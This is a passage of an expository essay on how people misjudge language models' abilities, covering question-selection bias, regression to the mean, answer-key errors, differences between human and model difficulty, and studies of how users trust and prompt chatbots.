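Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) tested interviewers themselves, using unstructured interviews, where the interviewer decides what to ask. Students each predicted two fellow students' grades for that semester. They had useful background information on both, including past grades, and interviewed one of them. The interviewers didn't know that some interviewees were answering by a rule that made their replies random. These interviewees were asked only questions with two possible answers, and the letters in the question's wording determined which answer they gave.

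Students predicted grades less accurately for the person they had interviewed than for the person they had not met, probably because their impressions from the interview drew their attention away from past grades, which were better evidence. Yet students who had received random answers felt they had learned about as much as those who had received honest ones. When other students were told about the procedure, they said they would rather have an interview with random answers than no interview.

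The researchers call the mechanism sensemaking. If an interviewer asks whether someone studies alone or with friends, either answer fits some plausible picture of a student, and the next question can build on it. An interviewer who gets a surprising reply can usually think of a reason for it. An interviewer's feeling of having learned something is therefore poor evidence that the answers contained any information.

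But control over the questions is probably not the main cause of this overconfidence. In a further experiment, people who only watched a random interview made sense of it about as readily as people who had conducted one. The interviewers had nothing to compare the answers with, because they never heard how the same person would have answered on another day or how a different person would have answered the same questions.

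### How knowing the answer hides the difficulty

The person who chooses a question usually also knows the answer. Gilbert and Malone cite research suggesting that people who know the solution to a problem can no longer appreciate how hard the problem would be for someone who doesn't.

In 1990, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythm of a well-known song on a table and predict whether a listener would recognise it. The tappers expected listeners to name about half the songs, but listeners named 3 out of 120. Tappers hear the melody in their heads as they tap and find it difficult to imagine the taps without it, while listeners hear only a series of knocks.

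A tapper who expects the listener to name the song half the time, and sees them almost always fail, could easily conclude that the listener is slow. Knowing the answer would then lead questioners to underrate answerers, but the questioners in the quiz game did not underrate them. Newton's experiment, though, measured tappers' predictions of success, not their opinions of the listener's ability. The task was also unfamiliar, since few people have had to recognise a song from taps, while most have been stumped by a quiz question.

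### Why the quiz game may be different

Private information protected questioners in the quiz game from overrating themselves. They remembered the topics they had avoided and knew that ten good questions had used up some of their best material. But people lack the information they need to judge how their questions affect somebody else's answers, because they don't know how that person would have answered questions that nobody asked.

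This explains why questioners rated themselves as average, but not why they rated the contestants as average too. That may be partly because the researchers had asked for challenging questions, so the questioners presumably expected wrong answers. A wrong answer to a hard question is also easy to attribute to the question. A lively story about a party, however, seems to reveal the speaker's character, and nothing in it reminds the interviewer of having asked for it.

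The quiz questioners may also have had a low opinion of the contestants and hidden it out of politeness. Rating a partner as conservative is not especially rude, so Gilbert and Jones's participants had less reason to hide their views, and they did fail to allow fully for their own influence. The questioners' fair-minded ratings are therefore somewhat weaker evidence that people who control the questions judge well.

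### What applying these results to models assumes

In all these experiments, people judged other people. Applying the leading-question results to a language model assumes that the model goes along with a question's premise as readily as the interviewees did. Models sometimes do, as on the trap questions Wu and colleagues built, but those questions don't show how often models do so in ordinary use.

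Most of the experiments also concern personality or opinions, which are easier to draw out with a question than ability is. Anyone can tell a story about a party when asked, but a leading question cannot get a correct proof from someone who has no idea how to write one. A questioner can still change how capable a model appears by giving hints, as Jo did in the follow-up question about the car wash, or by wording the task badly. So if people neglect their influence on models as they do with other people, they will overrate a model when they overlook a hint they gave and underrate it when they overlook their own confusing wording.

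The mental effort may also differ. Chat users can stop, reread the exchange and change one word of the prompt to see what happens, none of which Gilbert and Jones's participants could do. Users also don't need to make a good impression on a chatbot. Both differences should make it easier to correct a first judgment, though a user trying to finish a piece of work may be just as distracted as an interviewer.

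The example of the night manager suggests that some users could misjudge a model for a long time without noticing. Someone whose vague prompts always get poor answers may decide that the model is weak and keep correctly predicting poor answers to those prompts. They would discover the mistake only if they changed the prompts or saw a colleague get good work from the same model.

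## How does choosing the questions distort an estimate of ability?

People who choose the questions can allow for their influence only if they know how much it changes the score. It can barely change the score or reduce it to zero, depending on how they chose. The worked examples below use invented round numbers, followed by real figures where researchers have measured something similar.

### Picking questions the model can't answer

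Suppose there are 1,000 facts that a quiz could cover. A person knows 300 of them and a model knows 900, and whether the person knows a fact has no bearing on whether the model does. The facts then divide up like this:

| | Model knows | Model doesn't know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person knows | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Person doesn't know | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Suppose a model knows three times as many facts as a person, including 630 that the person doesn't know, while the person knows 30 that the model doesn't. If the person picks ten questions from those 30 facts, the model scores 0 out of 10.

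The person can't tell in advance which 30 facts those are, but can find some by trial and error. The model answers nine in ten of the person's questions correctly, so collecting ten failures takes about 97 questions on average. If the person then shows friends only the ten failures, the model appears to score zero instead of 90%.

If the person instead picks ten questions at random from the 300, the model should get about nine right, which matches what it knows. So in this example, asking only about things you know doesn't make the model look worse. The distortion comes from choosing questions according to how the model answered them. This can also raise the score, since ten questions from the 270 shared facts would give the model 10 out of 10. But when a model already knows 90% of the facts, selection can raise its score by at most 10 percentage points and can lower it by as much as 90.

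If a second person who also knows 300 facts takes the model's place, and one person asks ten random questions from his or her own 300, the other should get three right. That result is accurate for someone who knows 30% of the facts. But the questioner knows all ten answers, so the questioner's 30% looks like 100%. This fits the 1977 quiz game, where observers overrated only the questioners.

Real knowledge is less independent than this. Dubourg, Morin and Mercier (2025), in *Using the Nested Structure of Knowledge to Infer What Others Know*, propose that human knowledge is nested, meaning that people who know rare facts usually know the common ones too. If the model's 900 facts included all of the person's 300, the person could not stump it. A setter can therefore stump a more knowledgeable answerer only if the setter knows something the answerer doesn't.

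### Keeping the questions that a model fails

Some test authors automate this search by running a model on a large pool of questions and keeping the ones it gets wrong. Suppose the pool has 1,000 questions. The model gets 900 of them right 98% of the time and the other 100 right only 20% of the time, so its average score is 90.2%. In one run, it should fail about 18 of the easier questions and 80 of the harder ones, and the author keeps these 98.

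The model scores 0% on the kept questions in the run used for selection, because only questions it failed were kept. If it tries them again, it should get nearly all of the 18 easier ones and 16 of the 80 harder ones right, or about 34%. The score rises even though the model hasn't improved, because some of its earlier failures were bad luck that mostly won't repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

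A retest score of 34% is still far below 90.2%, because hard questions make up 82% of the kept set but only 10% of the pool. Running the model more times before selecting questions doesn't fix this. If the author keeps only questions that the model fails twice in a row, about 64 remain, nearly all of them hard, and the model should get about 20% right on a third try. That score is a good estimate of the model's ability on hard questions but a very poor one for the whole pool.

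Filtering can also distort comparisons between models. A second model that is right on 90.2% of the pool but has unrelated weaknesses would score about 90% on the 98 kept questions, while the model used for filtering would score 34% on a retest. The second model would look far better, although the two are equally good.

Chance can easily be mistaken for a real effect, as an audit of SkillsBench shows. This test measures whether coding agents do better when they can read "skills", which are folders of instructions and reference material. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, reanalysed 7,554 of its runs. Skills seemed to make agents worse at 17 of 83 tasks, but none of these losses was statistically significant. Thirteen of the 17 tasks appeared in two separate batches of runs, and for eight of those 13, skills seemed to help in one batch and hurt in the other.

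Zhang and Long also tested a rule that used an agent's score without skills to decide whether to load them. When they evaluated the rule on the same runs it had used to decide, it seemed to add 2 to 3 percentage points. But when they shuffled the labels so that skills could have no effect, it still seemed to add 4 to 7 points. On fresh runs, they found no significant improvement.

### When the answer key is wrong

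Even without filtering, the failures a test records are not a fair sample of what a model can't do, because some come from errors in the test. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong for 30 of them. A model that gets 95% of the 970 sound questions right fails about 48.5 of them. It also fails all 30 faulty questions, assuming its answers never match the wrong key. Of its 78.5 recorded failures, about 38% come from errors in the answer key.

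The better the model, the larger the share of its recorded failures that come from errors in the answer key. If 3% of the questions are faulty, these errors account for 13% of the recorded failures of a model that gets 80% of the sound questions right, and 76% for a model that gets 99% right. Someone who reads through a strong model's failures to find out what it can't do may therefore spend most of the time looking at the setter's errors. A test made only of the questions a model failed has the same problem. If the model gets 95% of the sound questions right, 38% of the questions in that test will be faulty.

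*The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) tested people and models on Dutch word puzzles, each with three clues to one word. For example, "advocaat" is the surname of a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and the Dutch word for a lawyer. Van Noord and Voors checked by hand the answers that their key had marked wrong. Three of the 28 from GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model they tested, were valid alternatives that they hadn't thought of. So were three of 47 from a weaker version, GPT-5.6 Luna, and one of 79 from the best person who did the whole test. All 188 from a small Dutch model were wrong. The counts are small, but the share of these answers that were valid rises with ability, as the arithmetic predicts.

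The marking program can also be at fault. On one SkillsBench task involving an earthquake, Zhang and Long found that the program accepted a distance only if it was within 0.01 km of a figure calculated with a particular map projection that wasn't specified in the instructions. An ordinary great-circle distance scored zero.

### How much one answer should change an estimate

An estimate can go wrong even when nobody has filtered the questions and the key is correct, if the person judging misreads how hard the questions were. Mercier, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Who knows what?*, use a standard formula from educational testing to work out how much a single answer should change an estimate of ability. They measure a person's ability, *θ*, and a question's difficulty, *β*, on the same scale:

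P(success) = Φ((*θ* − *β*) / *ε*)

Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The noise term *ε* represents how much luck affects the answer. The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it rises the further ability exceeds difficulty. An observer starts with an idea of how ability varies in the population and, after seeing an answer, uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the levels of ability that made that answer likely.

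Suppose that ability in the population has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that *ε* is also 1. An observer who knows nothing else about the answerer starts with an estimate of 0. One answer then changes the estimate as follows:

| Difficulty of the question | Chance that a random answerer fails | Change after a failure | Change after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (easy) | 8% | −1.32 | +0.11 |
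| +2 (hard) | 92% | −0.11 | +1.32 |

An estimate of −1.32 places the answerer below about nine-tenths of the population, while −0.11 is only just below the middle.

Now suppose someone sees a model miscount the letters in "strawberry". Almost any adult can count them correctly, so the observer takes the difficulty to be −2 and lowers the estimate by 1.32. But the model's input isn't split into individual letters, so for the model the difficulty might be +2. In that case the estimate should have fallen by only 0.11, and the observer has lowered it about twelve times as much as they should have. The same mistake can make a model look better than it is. If a model answers an exam question that most people would fail but that is easy for models, an observer who uses the human difficulty raises the estimate by 1.32 instead of 0.11. In both cases the observer updates correctly for the difficulty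 they assumed, and their only mistake is assuming that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for a model (human projection).

### How well people judge other people

People come close to following the formula when they judge other people's knowledge. In their first study, Mercier and colleagues reanalysed data that Dubourg and colleagues had collected from 848 Americans. Each participant learned that a stranger had correctly answered one randomly chosen question about American history, superheroes or the solar system, then predicted which of the other 14 questions in that quiz the stranger had also got right. Afterwards the participants took the quiz themselves, and their answers showed how often people who know one answer also know another.

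The average predictions accounted for 75% of the variation in these true probabilities. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in the predictions, compared with 59% and 39% for two simpler rules of thumb. One of these rules was to assume that anybody who gets a question right is at least as able as the question is difficult, and that every level of ability above that is equally likely.

The second study, with 772 new participants, included strangers who had got the question wrong. People's predictions were slightly more accurate after failures than after successes. In the third study, 296 people learned about one of a stranger's answers and chose which of six further questions would reveal most about what the stranger knew. They had a modest tendency to pick the more informative questions. A simple rule of asking something harder after a success and something easier after a failure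 predicted their choices slightly better than the full calculation did.

These results make it hard to argue that people are simply bad at inferring ability from answers. But the conditions were favourable. The researchers assigned the questions to strangers at random, so nobody had chosen questions after seeing who would fail them. Participants also knew how hard the questions were for other people, and their average estimates of difficulty correlated at 0.95 with the actual difficulty. Mercier and colleagues point out that sound reasoning can still give biased answers when its assumptions are wrong.

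People may overlook some conditions of a test that the task setter controls, such as the time limit. In a follow-up on mental arithmetic, *Inferring Arithmetic Skill from Speed and Accuracy*, Mercier, de Lanerolle and colleagues found that the same formula fitted people's judgments of how good others were at sums. But when the researchers told participants that a stranger had been given either 20 or 40 seconds per problem, the participants did not seem to take this into account.

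### Are the same questions hard for people and models?

People's sense of difficulty is a useful but unreliable guide to what is difficult for models. In the Dutch study, three people attempted each of 200 puzzles, so van Noord and Voors could compare how models did on puzzles that people found easy or hard. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Sol and the best open-weight model they tested.

| People who solved the puzzle | Number of puzzles | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemma 3 27B |
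|---|---|---|---|
| None of 3 | 43 | 72.5% | 21.3% |
| 1 of 3 | 47 | 90.4% | 33.3% |
| 2 of 3 | 53 | 93.4% | 41.5% |
| All 3 | 57 | 95.3% | 55.8% |

Both models did better on the puzzles that people found easier, but Sol still solved 72.5% of the puzzles that none of the three people solved. Somebody who set it only those puzzles, expecting them to be close to impossible, would see that score instead of its overall 88.8%.

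Professional exams show a weaker relationship. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models questions from four exams. They knew how difficult each question was for students; on the US medical licensing exam, more than 300 medical students had tried each one. The rank correlation between difficulty for the models and difficulty for people ranged from 0.13 for the medical exam to 0.39 for the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions test. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were the same, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

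The figure for the medical exam exaggerates the disagreement, because over 90% of the models solved about three-quarters of its questions, which left few failures by which to rank the questions. Even in the hardest third for students, 70% of the questions were easy for nearly all the models. The reverse was very rare. Across the four exams, at most 1.3% of the questions in the easiest third for students were too hard for more than half of the models. On exams written for people, somebody who relies on human difficulty will mostly give models too much credit for solving hard questions, and will seldom see them fail easy ones.

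Models do sometimes fail easy questions elsewhere. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with players of a Japanese quiz app on 3,968 of the app's questions. GPT-4o answered 95.0% correctly and the players 41.6%, although the players were racing to press a buzzer and could answer before seeing the whole question. One question asked for a portable camping light whose name comes from the Ancient Greek for "torch". Two-thirds of the players correctly answered "lantern", but GPT-4o often answered "torch".

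Sugiura and colleagues also found that two features of questions affected the model more than the players. GPT-4o was right 96.6% of the time when the answer had its own Wikipedia article, compared with 87.3% when it didn't. For the players, the difference was only about one percentage point. The models also had more trouble than people with questions that had numerical answers, such as how many US states have a coastline. A setter who likes counting questions about obscure subjects would therefore underestimate such a model, even without seeing its answers beforehand.

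Two other studies compare how hard questions are for models with human ratings of difficulty, which are weaker evidence because raters can misjudge what people find hard. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six sets of questions. The estimates mostly had little or no correlation with school grade, expert ratings and similar measures. *RIDE* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.34 between the difficulty of 2,000 mathematics questions for 35 models and ratings based on a standard for human competitors.

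If people and models differ in what they find hard, no single difficulty scale can describe both. In *Do great minds think alike?*, Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024) therefore replaced the single ability in the formula with five skills. Each question has a difficulty for each skill and a weight for how much that skill matters. They applied this method to the answers of 155 quiz players and about 70 AI systems. The players were better at working out what vague, indirect clues referred to, while the largest models were better at recalling specific facts about events and places. Models have improved greatly since then, so the players may have lost their advantage, but the method still shows why a question's difficulty depends on who is answering it.

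### When can a setter undo the bias?

A setter who knows how the questions were selected and remembers the results on the rest can often correct the estimate completely. The person who needed 97 questions to find ten failures can count the other 87, and the author who kept 98 questions out of 1,000 knows that the model got the other 902 right. An observer who sees only the selected questions can't make this correction.

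Suppose a model is equally likely to be strong, failing 2% of ordinary questions, or weak, failing 20%. Someone shows you one failure. If you assume the question was picked at random, the chance that the model is weak rises from 50% to 91%. But suppose you learn that the setter asked 50 questions and decided in advance to show you one failure if there were any. A weak model would almost certainly fail at least one of the 50, and a strong one would do so 64% of the time, so the chance that the model is weak is only 61%. The setter, who saw all 50 answers, also knows that this was the only failure. A strong model fails exactly one question in 50 about 37% of the time, and a weak one about 0.02% of the time, so the setter should be more than 99.9% sure that the model is strong.

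The correction is impossible if nobody counted the discarded questions. A set of 98 failures could have come from 1,000 questions and a model that is right 90% of the time, or from 200 questions and a model that is right 51% of the time. A reader who knows that the author kept only failures can reject the 0% score as an estimate of the model's ability, but can't tell which of these accuracies is closer to the truth.

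Fresh questions can replace some of the missing information. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examines the same problem with leaderboards, where the top model has probably been lucky as well as good, so its score is too high. In one test, the researchers split each benchmark's tasks at random, chose a model using one half and scored it on the other. The score was unbiased because the second half played no part in the choice, though it was noisier because it was based on fewer tasks. They also found that a statistical correction, based on repeatedly resampling the tasks, removed most of the bias without new tasks. Both methods need the original pool, or at least similar tasks. A retest on the filtered questions alone, like the one that gave 34%, corrects for luck but can't recover the 90.2%.

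Errors in the key are easier to correct if the answers have been kept. In the example with 30 faulty questions, someone who knows only that 3% of the key is wrong can turn the recorded score of 92% back into 95%, but can't tell which failures were real. To find out, they would have to check the 78 or 79 recorded failures by hand, which is much less work than checking all 1,000 questions.

To correct for misjudged difficulty, a setter needs to know how other models did on the same questions. Kordi and colleagues had that information for thousands of models, and their difficulty estimates also predicted which questions were harder for newer models outside that data. A chat user who has just made up a question has no such data, and asking the model how hard the question is may not help much. When Li and colleagues had models rate the difficulty of exam questions, the ratings were only slightly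 better than chance at predicting which questions those models got wrong.

Even complete records leave out the questions that the setter couldn't write. The person in the first example could ask about all 300 facts they know, record every result and find that the model knows 270 of them. This suggests that the model knows 90% of all 1,000 facts only if those 300 are typical of the rest. Without that assumption, the model could know anywhere from none to all of the other 700 facts, for a total between 270 and 970.

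## Do chat users misjudge models from the questions they ask?

A chat user rarely has the records needed to correct for a lopsided set of questions. Most people try a model on a few tasks, decide whether the answers were good, and guess from them how it will do on the next task. They can misjudge the answers, or judge them correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. In most experiments on this, researchers chose the questions participants saw, so the experiments test how people reason from a model's answers but not whether people allow for having picked the questions themselves.

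### Generalising from one answer to another

Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalization function" for how people generalise from answers they have seen. They write it as *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), a person's belief that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly after seeing its answer to a different question, *x*′.

The study collected 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks meant to be difficult for language models. Participants, who did not choose the questions, estimated how likely an unnamed model was to get one right, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate.

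For most random pairs of questions, seeing one answer didn't change people's estimate for the other. The researchers therefore trained a program on the early responses to find pairs for which it was more likely to. The program predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. Giving more weight to failures can be reasonable when people expect a model to do well, because a failure is then more surprising.

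Acting on these beliefs can make a better model less useful. Suppose a user has 100 problems each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. The imagined model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, while a weaker model can do only arithmetic. If the user realises that the weaker model can do only arithmetic, they give it just those 100 problems and it solves them all. If they assume that the stronger model can do all mathematics, they give it all 300 and it gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the user is equally well off with either model, and if it does more harm, they are better off with the weaker one.

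Vafa and colleagues tested eight real models for this problem, using their program to estimate what people would believe about each. When a user would give a model any question it seemed at least 50% likely to get right, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569 out of 1. When the user required 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored best, at 0.392.

The reversal is small, with only 0.013 between the best and worst scores for the cautious user. Those scores come from predicted beliefs, not from observing people hand work to these models. The researchers also divided each score by the highest score the model could have reached, which removes most of the credit for failing less often. At the 99% level, the score mainly reflects how much people doubt a model on the questions it fails, whether it fails a tenth of them or half. GPT-4's low score therefore means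 that people trusted it slightly too much on the questions it failed, probably because they had more often seen it get the earlier question right. It doesn't mean that GPT-4 would make more mistakes than Alpaca on the same work.

In a small additional study, Vafa and colleagues compared judgments of models with judgments of people, using high-school chemistry questions and logic puzzles. They told participants that each answer came from either a person or an AI system, but not which. The more confident participants were that a person would get the next question right, the more likely that person was to do so. For models, the relationship was much less clear. Ashesh Rambachan, one of the researchers, explained in MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* (2024) that models do not show "patterns of expertise like people would."

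The human answers came from only 15 people. Participants couldn't use a different rule for machines, because they didn't know when they were judging one. The comparison suggests that the rule people use for each other works less well for models, but it doesn't suggest that people would keep using that rule if they knew they were judging a model.

### Do people assume that models find the same things hard?

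Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, did tell participants whom they were judging. They express human projection as a formula, in which *λ* is its strength:

perceived difficulty for AI = *λ* × difficulty for people + (1 − *λ*) × actual difficulty for AI

If *λ* is 0, people correctly judge what is hard for the model. If *λ* is 1, they assume that the same things are hard for the model as for them.

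The researchers tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school mathematics test. They measured a problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so a problem's difficulty for people did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

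In the experiment, 911 people tried ten of the problems and estimated how likely ChatGPT was to have solved each one. Their average estimate, 80%, was almost exactly right. But the average fell from about 90% for the problems people found easiest to 65% for the hardest, so participants overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

The researchers then showed participants how ChatGPT had done on one other problem. Participants raised their estimates more after it solved a problem that was hard for people, and lowered them more after it failed an easy one, though neither difference was justified for ChatGPT. According to the fitted results, a success on one of the hardest problems raised the estimate by about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest, and a failure on one of the easiest lowered it by about 5 points more than a failure on one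 of the hardest.

GPT-3.5 is now far out of date. On most of the question sets described earlier, human and model difficulty were at least weakly related. Where they are related, some projection of human difficulty onto models is sensible, but it is a mistake to rely on human difficulty more than the relationship warrants.

### What a viral trick question does

If people reason this way, a question like the one about the car wash should be unusually damaging to a model's reputation, because the answer looks obvious. Yet 28.5% of people in Rapidata's poll got it wrong by choosing to walk. By Dreyfuss and Raux's measure, that makes the question about as hard as the average problem in their set, which 30.3% of people got wrong. Readers who already know the catch will probably think the question is much easier than that, and so conclude more from a model's failure than they should.

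When a question reaches people because other models failed it, their own chatbot's failure on it is weak evidence of how that chatbot handles ordinary requests. People who try the question may still feel that they are running an independent test.

Viral successes may mislead people at least as much as viral failures. In the TIMSS experiment, how hard a question was for humans affected participants' reactions to successes about twice as strongly as their reactions to failures. This may be partly because participants were predicting results on hard problems, which are more similar to a hard problem the model solved than to an easy one it failed. Someone who reads that a model has solved a famous mathematical problem could therefore trust it too much with their household accounts.

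### Handing over everything or nothing

If people think a model has a single level of ability, and that hard tasks are hard for everyone, they should tend to give it all their work or none. They would expect a model that beats people on hard problems to beat them on easy ones too.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this prediction with two sets of mathematics problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of both. For each of 60 problems, 117 participants decided whether a person or the AI should attempt it, and then saw whether their choice had succeeded. Finally, they decided who should do ten more problems from each set. Their options would produce the following results on average:

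| Who does the problems | Right answers on 10 easy problems | Right answers on 10 hard problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do both sets | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI does both sets | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| People do the easy set, AI the hard set | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |

About half the participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The others worked with a "black box" that had no human features. Among Morgan users, 34% gave the AI both sets, compared with 15% of black box users. Only 55% of Morgan users made the best choice, compared with 73% of black box users.

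The black box also lowered people's expectations of the AI in general, but even after the researchers allowed for this, fewer people gave the AI everything when it was a black box. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box also made people less likely to give the AI everything, but no more likely to make the best choice. Many people in that sample had misjudged which set was harder for people, so the researchers labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" for the later sample.

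Giving the AI every problem was a fairly small mistake here. It lost about one right answer in 20, while giving the AI none would have lost more than four. Participants controlled who answered the problems, but not which problems came up.

### Strange mistakes

The same researchers also ran an experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked, so its typical mistake is to give a good answer to a different question. The researchers showed 905 parents and expecting parents five real exchanges between Dewey and other users. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless.

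For about half the parents, the useless answers were understandable mistakes. For example, when a user asked which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey explained where in the car to install one. The other parents saw equally useless but stranger answers, such as advice on baby food brands in response to the same question.

All the parents lowered their estimates of how often Dewey would answer correctly, but the drop was 80% larger after the strange mistakes. When the researchers offered a choice between a link to Dewey and a link to a list of parenting articles, 39% of the parents who had seen strange mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, only about 6 people in the first group (1.3%) and 15 in the second (3.3%) used Dewey.

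Users rate a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so the strange mistakes seem to have put some parents off a chatbot that would usually have helped them. Commenting to MIT on Vafa and colleagues' results, the behavioural economist Alex Imas said something similar could happen when people don't know where a model will fail, because they run into more of its mistakes and may give up on it.

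These parents were reading other people's questions. Someone who asked about car seats and got an answer about baby food might be even more annoyed, but could also reword the question and find out whether the wording had caused the mistake.

### What people expect before they ask anything

People also bring expectations to their first conversation with a model. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either an AI system or another person. Those who never learned the real scores expected an AI system to beat them by an average of 3.0 questions out of 12, and another person by 0.8.

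The other participants saw the real scores after every set. They adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. The researchers had matched the AI systems to particular people by score, but even at the end, participants rated the more accurate systems about 0.6 questions above equally accurate people. They also expected an AI system's scores on art history, video games, cities and mathematics to be more alike than a person's, so they tended to underrate a system on its best topics and overrate it on its worst.

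This experiment took place in January 2023 with systems that did no better than people. Expecting a three-question lead overestimated those systems, but it might underestimate a current model.

People's expectations of a model can also persist after they use it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 to Claude 4. Each person first read either an accurate description of their model or a description of a stronger or weaker one from the same company. They then used the model to recreate a picture, write to a potential employer and invent funny phrases from sets of initials. The researchers set these tasks, but participants wrote their own prompts.

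Before the three tasks, people who had read an inflated description rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an unflattering one. Afterward, the gap was smaller but remained, even though the people with inflated descriptions had, by design, weaker models on average. If their ratings had depended only on what the models could do, they should have ended up lower than the other group's.

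Morabito and colleagues also found that whether the model had met people's expectations, and how much more capable they felt working with it, predicted how much their opinion of it changed. The quality of the work they produced did not. The researchers conclude that users are "rating the pitch, not the product". This goes too far, because someone who expects a good model and gets one has no reason to change their opinion, however good the work is. Quality could therefore strongly affect people's final ratings without predicting how much the ratings changed. The quality scores were also unreliable. GPT-5 marked the work, and its marks correlated with those of human raters at only about 0.3, which was also how well the human raters agreed with each other.

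The descriptions may also have changed what people typed. On the task with the initials, people who had read inflated descriptions sent more and shorter messages than people who had read unflattering ones. They also contributed less themselves and submitted phrases closer to the model's own wording. Some of this could be due to the models, since people with a weaker one may have had to keep asking for something better. But if expectations do change how people prompt, they also change the evidence people later use to judge the model.

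### Judging answers that users can't check

In the studies so far, participants either learned whether a model's answers were correct or could judge the results for themselves. In ordinary use, people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to tell whether the model got it right.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, though the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. People judged better when the researchers had the models word their explanations to reflect the models' confidence. The researchers supplied the questions, but a user who asks about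 an unfamiliar subject also has to judge the answer partly by how it sounds.

Looking things up may not solve this problem. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to work through 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered surgery, two areas of law and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated which answer was right, read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final estimate. They knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right about 75% of the time.

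Participants were more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers, so the research helped them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones. But they got only 73% to 74% of the questions right, about as many as if they had accepted every answer the model gave.

Participants' notes suggest why. When they found nothing that contradicted the model, they often took this as support for its answer. One participant, who had accepted a wrong answer about evidence law, wrote: "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Finding no contradiction is good evidence only if the search would probably have found one if the answer were wrong, and a non-specialist with 20 minutes often wouldn't. Half the participants also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up, but these did not improve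 their accuracy. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants answered difficult two-choice questions and could ask an older model whatever they liked. Those who chatted freely got 69% right, while the model alone got 75%. So being able to question the model didn't help these participants work out when to trust it.

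Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed conversations from an earlier experiment in which people with a model had done better on MMLU questions than either people or the model alone. People who got the right answer had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who didn't (5.6). The researchers suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. This strategy works even if people can't spot the model's errors. The message counts are weak evidence that participants used it, though, since people probably also send more messages when a question is hard.

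These results come from non-experts working on specialist questions. A lawyer asking about contract law, or a programmer who can run the code, should notice a wrong answer much more easily.

### How users' own wording changes the answers

Users can also get a poor answer because they asked a different question from the one they meant to. When Chang and colleagues gave people exam questions to answer with a model's help, only 34% of the conversations resembled benchmark tests, with the user entering the question almost word for word and submitting the model's answer.

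The researchers examined more than 300 conversations in which people gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right on its own. The model had stated the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. In 69% of the conversations, the user's first real prompt was not a close copy of the exam question. Often the user asked a related but different question, for example by leaving out information needed to solve a mathematics problem.

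The model's poor answer is weak evidence of how it would handle the complete problem, though a user in this position could easily conclude that it is bad at mathematics. A good assistant might still have noticed that something was missing and asked for it. Unlike someone who sees only the answer, the user can compare the prompt with the original question, but in everyday use that question may exist only in the user's head.

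Sometimes the conversation helped instead. Chang and colleagues also examined cases in which people reached the right answer to a question that GPT-4o nearly always failed on its own. In 49% of these, the model gave the right answer at some point in the conversation. This suggests that some users draw out abilities that a standard test misses, but it doesn't show how often, because the researchers had selected conversations that ended in a right answer.

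People chatting with GPT-4o were less accurate than the model alone on 57% of the questions and more accurate on 15%. With the weaker Llama model, they were less accurate on 39% and more accurate on 44%, partly because they caught some of its mistakes. Someone who compares models by their own results from chatting with them would therefore tend to underestimate the stronger model's lead.

### When people choose their own tasks

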